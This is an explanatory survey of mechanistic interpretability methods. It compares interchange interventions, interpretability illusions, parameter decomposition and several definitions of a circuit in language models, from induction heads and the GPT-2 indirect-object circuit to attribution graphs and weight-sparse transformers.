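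An exhaustive check doesn't fill this gap. It can show that a description is correct for every input, but "Modular addition without black-boxes" objects that such a check amounts to a list as long as the behaviour it describes, and that it isn't feasible when there are many more inputs. The task doesn't determine the variables either. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of enumeration on a family of related networks and found that some learned the "clock" algorithm and others a different one, which they called "pizza". So even for a tiny network with one arithmetical task, finding the right variables took more than one attempt. The convincing claims to have found a network's true variables still seem to come from toy models like this one.

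### Matching any network to any algorithm

Csordás and colleagues' "onion" networks show that variables don't always lie along fixed directions, so it is tempting to let the map between network and algorithm be non-linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

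- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every activation identifies its input, a complicated enough map can recover the inputs used in a swap and compute the algorithm's answer. If every answer is reachable, the map can then output an activation that makes the network produce that answer. So the map runs the algorithm, and the network only reads out the result. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and admit that these two assumptions may fail in some real networks.

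In experiments, maps like this were easy to learn. One task was to say whether two comparisons, *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *x*₃ = *x*₄, have the same result, where each *x* is a list of four numbers. With rotations as maps, a small trained network matched the natural algorithm well in its early layers but much less well in the third. A researcher might have concluded from this that the two comparisons happen early. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even in a network with random weights. One algorithm, which stores a copy of *x*₁, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, but further tests suggested that this was because the non-linear map was too small.

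They also tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. With random weights, the match was 100% accurate. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. These results go further than the theorem, which only covers networks that solve the task.

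The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues accept this when there is reason to think the variables are linear. But researchers often use these tests to find out how a network represents something, and allowing only linear maps assumes part of the answer. As the largest Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues took this as a hint in favour of linear representation, but said they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

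A better response is to require that the map work in new situations. The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names. The failure did not appear on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set can be too easy. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow, and warn that loose rules would admit too many claims about what a system represents.

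Neither response sets an exact limit on how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed control tasks and ways of penalising complexity, but never agreed on a rule. Comparing the results with those from a randomly initialised network at least shows how much of a score comes from the map.

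### Can a patch create the variable it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that linear maps can give misleading results too. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

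If you patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 by copying the third unit, the hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as you would expect. If you instead copy along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. This patch carries part of the change in the disconnected unit into the dormant one. The two units seem to hold the input together, although the network never uses them that way. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

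They looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The variable was which name comes first, and each patch was meant to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP layer they searched contributes very little to this task, but distributed alignment search still found a direction in it that seemed to work. In the table, "gap closed" is the average reduction in the difference between the two names' scores, and a value above 100% means the model now tends to favour the wrong name.

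| What the patch copied | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP layer had more effect than copying the whole layer. Most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of the variable. They expect illusions to be common in MLP layers. This layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The same mechanism might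 explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction also has a disconnected part, because a change in the third unit can cancel out a change in the second. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that a patch along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a genuine variable.

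That calculation depends on the length of the vector. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If you rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patched hidden layer is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the check. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the shortfall larger. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the output of such a small network depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the network's hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions.

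The general point behind the reply is stronger. Inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. A real variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part, so finding such a part proves little. The important measure is how much of the effect remains without it, which in GPT-2 differed greatly between the MLP layer and the residual stream.

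Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own work on another model had reached about 85%. They add that the "gap closed" measure can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 closes about half the gap without changing the answer. That is true when the two names are almost equally likely, but on these sentences GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Closing 46.7% of a gap that size would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with a similar effect would reverse the answer.

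The two groups agree on most of the facts but disagree about what a successful swap would show. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, with 70% of answers matching the prediction in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues hold that a variable has to carry the signal when the network runs normally, so a patch that opens an unused path creates a variable instead of finding one. Wu and colleagues see the unused path as a fact about the network's geometry that a good method should be able to discover. Makelov's standard is the relevant one for learning how a network produces its usual answers, though Wu's may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output.

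"Parasite Features" supports the stricter standard, but it isn't independent evidence, because the four researchers behind the dilemma result wrote it with four others. They considered a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A language model has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can join them so that swapping the gender changes the verb, and the model then appears to follow the rule in the swap test. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. The model may use the gender direction for other purposes, unlike the disconnected unit in the toy network.

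Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but the researchers found the same pattern with a plausible one. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so the algorithm taught in schools carries a one. Swapping in the "carry" variable from 18 + 11, which has nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama 3.1 8B where this swap worked well. However, removing the subspace reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is not conclusive on its own, because the model may have made up for the missing subspace in some other way. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no algorithm for addition would do.

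They proved that linear maps can always make such connections under certain conditions, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions. To support a claim about a variable, a researcher therefore needs to show both that a swap succeeds and that the network relies on the same part when nobody intervenes.

### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Interchange interventions test an algorithm that someone has already proposed, whereas parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them.

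The method treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components that add up to the original. Here is a single weight matrix, split in two ways:

| | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (0.6, 0.8 / 0, 0) | (0, 0 / 0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8 / 0.8, −0.6) |
| Split B | (0.6, 0 / 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8 / 0, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8 / 0.8, −0.6) |

The slash separates the rows. If the input is the "French" direction (0.6, 0.8), the output is (1, 0). In split A, the second part contributes nothing to this output, while split B needs both parts. For the "question" direction (0.8, −0.6), split A needs only its second part, and split B again needs both. If a layer mostly receives one of these inputs at a time, split A is the better description because it uses fewer parts for each input.

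*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method estimates how important each component is for an input, keeps the most important ones and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It assumes "parameter linearity", meaning that the mechanisms add together in the weights. This assumption resembles the linear representation hypothesis but concerns weights, so evidence about directions in activations doesn't show whether it's true.

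*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs by building components from simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another, like the parts of split A. The method also learns which pieces each input needs, and tests this by removing random combinations of the others. The paper defines a network's "mechanisms" as any set of components that adds up to the weights, uses as few of them as possible for each input, and keeps them as simple as possible.

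*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter condition, that any combination of the unneeded components can be removed without harming the output, even the most damaging combination an adversarial search can find. If two components cancel each other out, removing both makes no difference, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the answer. An adversarial search is likely to find such a pair, which random removals may miss. The researchers expect this condition to also prevent the splitting problem in sparse autoencoders.

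The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and split less. In attention layers, a single piece often spanned several heads, which suggests that heads are not the natural units. They also edited some of the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, and the edit had the expected effect.

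A mechanism in this sense is an operation rather than a variable. In *y* = *x* + 5, it corresponds to the step that adds five, not to *x* or *y*. Operations and variables are closely related, since a part of the network that reads from a direction uses the value along it as a variable. But the definition leaves open whether there is a single correct set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They call components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

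## What counts as a circuit?

An explanation of how a network does something has to identify the variables or operations involved and describe how they work together. Researchers usually call the second part a circuit. They differ over what the parts of a circuit are, what connects them, and what the whole has to do to qualify.

### Features joined by weights

In the 2020 definition by Olah and colleagues, a circuit's parts are features inside an image classifier, usually single neurons, and its connections are the network's weights. Many of their circuits, including the one behind the curve detectors, had fewer than a dozen features.

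A circuit of this kind has to be readable, meaning that someone who knows what the connected neurons respond to should be able to read an algorithm off the weights between them. It doesn't have to reach a minimum score or account for any of the network's final answers, such as the label "dog" for a picture. The curve circuit, for example, explains only why a neuron in an early layer becomes active.

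Even these circuits simplify the network. Olah and colleagues left out many weaker connections to the curve detectors, and some of the weights they displayed were the product of two successive steps, ignoring the ReLU between them. Their definition doesn't require measuring how much such omissions matter.

### Two heads that complete a repeated pattern

In language models, attention heads became the usual parts of a circuit. At each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. The dot product of a token's query with an earlier token's key determines how strongly the head attends from the later token to the earlier one. The head then writes a mixture of the values, weighted by attention, into the later token's residual stream.

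A "circuit" can be half of one attention head. Researchers call the weights that produce a head's queries and keys its QK circuit, and the weights that determine what the head copies its OV circuit.

The best-known circuit in language models is a pair of heads in different layers. It completes repeated patterns, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". It works in three steps:

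1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one token back and writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys containing this information. It therefore attends to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

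The induction head depends on the earlier head because the residual stream at "ley" would otherwise contain no information about "Durs". The earlier head writes that information into the stream, and the induction head reads it when computing its keys. The pair also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, since it relies only on the repetition.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* described this mechanism in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) acknowledges that the definition of an induction head had been "a bit vague" and had covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Its stricter definition uses repeated sequences of random tokens. On these sequences, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and must raise the score of the token it attends to. The definition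 tests behaviour, so a head can meet it regardless of which earlier component supplies the information.

"Induction head" can therefore mean one head with a certain behaviour or a pair of heads with a certain mechanism. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, uses both meanings in one passage. It defines circuits as linked features and weights, calls induction heads a type of circuit made of two attention heads, and then calls the second of those heads the induction head.

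The evidence for the two meanings also differs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The models needed the induction heads, but this ablation doesn't show how the heads find the right token.

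Evidence about the mechanism can come from the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence. This is closer to the 2020 ideal of reading an algorithm from weights, but in a simplified setting.

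### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for everything GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one described earlier: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit (the score a model gives a possible next token) than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, was 3.56.

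Wang and colleagues describe a model as a graph whose nodes can be neurons, attention heads or other terms in the calculation, and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and note that this is coarser than the 2020 definition. In practice, their nodes were attention heads at particular token positions. They found 26 heads, out of 144 in the model:

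| Kind of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Writes information about "John" into the stream at the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", picks up the signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
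| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Helps to supply the answer if the name movers are missing |

The "S" stands for the subject, "John". The output of the four induction heads helps to show that "John" has already appeared and where. This differs from their usual function, which would produce the wrong answer, "went", so a head's behaviour on random text isn't enough to determine its role in a given circuit.

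Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces what one head passes directly to another component with what it passed in a run on a different sentence, while holding the other heads fixed. They then checked the role of each kind of head separately. For example, they multiplied the vectors for various names by each name mover's weights, and the input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens over 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

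They also changed the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, one about which name to avoid and the other about its position. The position signal matters more. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John".

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves that a name occurs at a certain place, but not which name it is or whether it appears twice. The choice of sentences therefore determines which information the averages supply and which must come from the circuit. The researchers also left all the MLP layers running without counting them as part of the circuit, and the model can't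 do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit *C* in a model *M*. They write *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally, and *C* ∖ *K* for the circuit with a set of heads *K* removed.

**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the whole model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

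The result was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out something important. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer alone. A circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful, but a reader who knew only about that one would wrongly expect the model to break if it were removed.

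**Completeness** catches this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the following should be small:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

If *C* is one of the two identical mechanisms and *K* is all of *C*, removing *K* leaves nothing of the circuit while the model works as before, so the difference is large. The researchers couldn't test every possible set. The difference was small for the random sets they tried and for whole kinds of heads, but when they searched for damaging sets, they found one with a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The worst sets usually mixed several kinds of heads, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

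**Minimality** asks whether each head *v* is needed. There should be some set *K* of other heads for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

Removing *K* first allows for redundancy, because in the example with two mechanisms, a part of one matters only after the other is removed. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a low threshold, and the next section covers stricter ones.

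The backup name movers show how much the choice of tests affects which heads are included in a circuit. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. These backup heads do little in normal operation, so the researchers would have had no reason to include them if they had tested only for faithfulness. They included the eight whose effect exceeded 2%. They called this cut-off arbitrary, and the circuit's total of 26 heads depends on it.

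They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three heads whose attention was less clear. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. It did much worse than the full circuit on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole kinds of heads, though the search for damaging sets found similarly large failures in both circuits. Faithfulness alone would give no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

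Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model avoids names that appear twice, mentioning Mary again should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the story, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John didn't have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

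### Connections that survive automatic pruning

Finding those heads took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The user picks a task and chooses the nodes, which can be heads and MLP layers or something finer, such as neurons or a head's separate queries, keys and values. ACDC then selects which edges to keep.

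The method starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the task doesn't arise. It then measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the method leaves the edge out of the circuit.

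For example, suppose the divergence is already 0.10 and the threshold is 0.02. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.11, but kept if its removal would raise it to 0.15. Small increases can add up. If each of ten removals raises the divergence by 0.01, together they double it, though none reaches the threshold.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be higher than 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC "is not robust". On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges affected the result.

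"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" evaluates ACDC partly by how well it recovers published circuits, including Wang et al.'s circuit for the Mary and John sentence. This is a reasonable check on whether ACDC can replace the manual work of finding circuits. But a match between the recovered circuit and the published one can't show that either is complete, and Wang et al.'s circuit had failed the hardest test they set for it.

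The definition of a circuit also became less demanding in one respect. Wang and colleagues were looking for a subgraph that people can understand. For Conmy and colleagues, a researcher who has isolated the subgraph "has found a circuit", so a list of edges counts as a circuit even before anyone has worked out what its parts do.

Testing every edge separately is slow. Barez and colleagues describe a faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the value passed along the edge by the slope of the output with respect to that value. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly.

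### Graphs of dictionary units

An attention head or MLP layer usually does several unrelated things, so a graph of them may be hard to understand even if it is accurate. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead used the latents of sparse autoencoders as nodes. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and estimated the effect of each latent and each connection on the output. The circuit consists of the latents and connections whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.

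An autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so Marks and colleagues added the remaining error as a node. The latents plus the error equal the original activation exactly, which let them treat the latents as part of the model. But nobody can interpret an error node, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

They looked for circuits that choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars has/have". Their measure of faithfulness uses a baseline in which every node has its average value:

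faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

If the full model scores 4, the baseline scores 1 and the circuit scores 3.4, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. On average across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. The researchers concede that this comparison is biased against neurons, because one error node can contain a lot of information.

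The circuit they worked through by hand was less complete. It had 86 nodes and handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like do/does". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause between subject and verb and help carry the subject's number to the verb. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on these sentences came from parts of the model outside the circuit.

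Marks and colleagues also test "completeness", but more narrowly than Wang and colleagues do. They remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task, which is Wang's test with *K* equal to the entire circuit. This would detect a second copy of the mechanism but could miss problems like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 by removing smaller mixed sets.

The finer parts made the circuits more useful for editing. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then removed the latents in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% for profession and fell from 87.4% to 54.0% for gender, close to guessing.

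### A graph for one prompt, drawn on a stand-in model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also replaced part of the model, swapping the MLP layers for transcoders that imitate those layers' output. The result is a replacement model. They call a transcoder's units "features" rather than "latents" because they think "features" better conveys the units' role in the computation.

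The replacement is approximate. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text.

A local replacement model is a more exact version of the replacement model, built to study one prompt. It adds the transcoders' error on that prompt and fixes the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values in the original model. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly.

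The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active transcoder units, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another on this prompt. For example, if a unit is active at strength 2 and its weight to another unit is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that unit. A unit's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They typically keep a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the full graph explains.

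In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote their first letters, and from there to a unit that promotes "DAG".

The exact match with the original is weak evidence for such an explanation, because the added errors guarantee the match. Suppose an MLP layer squares its input and the stand-in doubles it. For an input of 3, the layer gives 9 and the stand-in gives 6, so the researcher adds an error of 3 to bring the stand-in's output to 9. If the input changes to 4 and the error stays the same, the layer gives 16 but the stand-in gives 11, because it still doubles its input instead of squaring it.

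Ameisen and colleagues warn that "our replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, by pushing that model's activations along a unit's direction and checking whether other units and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the predictions in broad terms, with some deviations. An untested attribution graph describes only the replacement model, so it has to pass such tests before it counts as evidence about the original.

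The method also doesn't explain attention patterns. It holds them fixed, so the graph shows what moves from one token to another but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the output, and the researchers suspect this is because it mainly affects attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a different method that explains attention by looking for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. It needs only one run of the original model and no replacement model.

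Descriptions of circuit-tracing tools vary in how much they claim. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The summary of *circuit-tracer*, a software library that draws these graphs, describes the output as "a full circuit / attribution graph", as though circuits and attribution graphs were the same thing.

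### Models trained to have readable circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from learned dictionaries may partly reflect the dictionaries rather than the model. They instead trained models on Python code while repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them individually.

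A node here is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is any nonzero weight between two nodes. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target with every other node held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely harmed performance on the task.

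The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in an early layer is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron as its key to find the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit, so the researchers hope they could have found the mechanism without choosing a task first.

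Researchers used a circuit for nested lists to make a less obvious prediction, that the model would make errors on long lists. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, so long nested lists should look like shallow ones. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model often failed to close them correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to work out where an error would occur.

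Weights that people can interpret may be useful outside any particular circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that in ordinary models, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

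These sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They have started training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two models' activations. But a sparse model used this way is another replacement model, so its circuits need the same checks against the original model as an attribution graph does.

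### Would everyone call the same finding a circuit?

Barez and colleagues define a circuit broadly enough to cover most of this work, as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes can be components, such as heads and MLP layers, or representational units, such as features, and its edges represent the flow or transformation of information. The nodes and edges must "jointly contribute" to some computation or behaviour, but the definition doesn't set a minimum contribution.

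| Usage | Parts | Connections | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features, often neurons | Weights in the original network | Reveal a readable algorithm |
| Induction circuit | Two attention heads | One head's output feeds the other's keys | Continue repeated patterns |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads at token positions | Interactions between heads | Be understandable and pass three tests on a task |
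| Conmy and colleagues | Chosen by the user | Edges that survive pruning | Keep predictions close to the model's |
| Marks and colleagues | Latents and error terms | Estimated causal effects | Recover performance, which should fail without it |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder units, tokens, errors and outputs | Direct contributions on one prompt | Account for one output and agree with interventions |
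| Gao and colleagues | Neurons and single channels | Nonzero weights | Do the task with as few nodes as possible |
| Barez and colleagues | Components or representational units | Flow or transformation of information | Contribute to a computation or behaviour |

The 26 heads in GPT-2 count as a circuit under the definitions of Wang, Conmy and Barez, but not under the 2020 definition, because a head isn't a feature and the researchers identified most of the heads' roles from interventions and attention patterns rather than from weights. An attribution graph of the same sentence would leave out the central step, because the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. The graph could show information flowing from "Mary" to the answer, but not why the model output "Mary".

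The curve circuit meets both the 2020 definition and the survey's. Wang's tests don't directly apply to it because they require a task scored at the model's output, but a researcher could adapt them by using the curve neuron's activation as the score.

The graph for "DAG" describes a single prompt, so it is not a circuit for a task in Wang's sense. It also doesn't meet the 2020 definition, which requires the original network's weights. Barez and colleagues accept it as a "query-level" circuit, which they distinguish from "task-level" circuits like Wang's. But their formal definition strictly requires a subgraph of the model's own computation, and a transcoder replaces some of that computation. The latents in Marks's circuits fit this definition more easily, because the original layers still perform all the computation and the autoencoders only re-express their outputs.

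The circuit for closing strings satisfies the most definitions. Its neurons respond to properties that people can name, the model's own weights connect them, and the model can do the task with only these neurons but does badly without them. Gao and colleagues found it in a model they had trained to make such circuits easy to find.

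## Does each behaviour have one circuit?

Many papers refer to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small as "the" circuit for indirect object identification. Experiments since 2024 have cast doubt on two ideas this phrase suggests: that a second careful search would find the same heads, and that a high score means the search has succeeded.

### One circuit, several scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. For example, suppose a circuit contributes 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", while a component outside the circuit always contributes 5. A later neuron outputs "yes" if the total is above 5 and "no" otherwise. Mean ablation replaces the outside component's contribution with its average, which is also 5, so the totals are 6 and 4 and the output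 is always right. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, so the totals are 1 and −1 and the output is always "no". If half the answers should be "yes", the score drops from 100% to 50%.

Both scores are valid. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit carries the information that varies between inputs, and zero ablation tests whether the circuit can work without even a constant contribution from the rest of the model.

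Real circuits can change just as much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia language models for circuits that choose between "is" and "are". When the researchers replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, the circuits kept on average 90% to 94% of each model's accuracy. When they used zeros instead, the circuits' accuracy was between 33% and 51%, no better than guessing.

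The score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. If a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, an experimenter can preserve only that connection (edge-level evaluation) or everything that A sends to any component (source-level evaluation). In the largest Pythia model, the same set of edges for a copying task had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, the more generous method.

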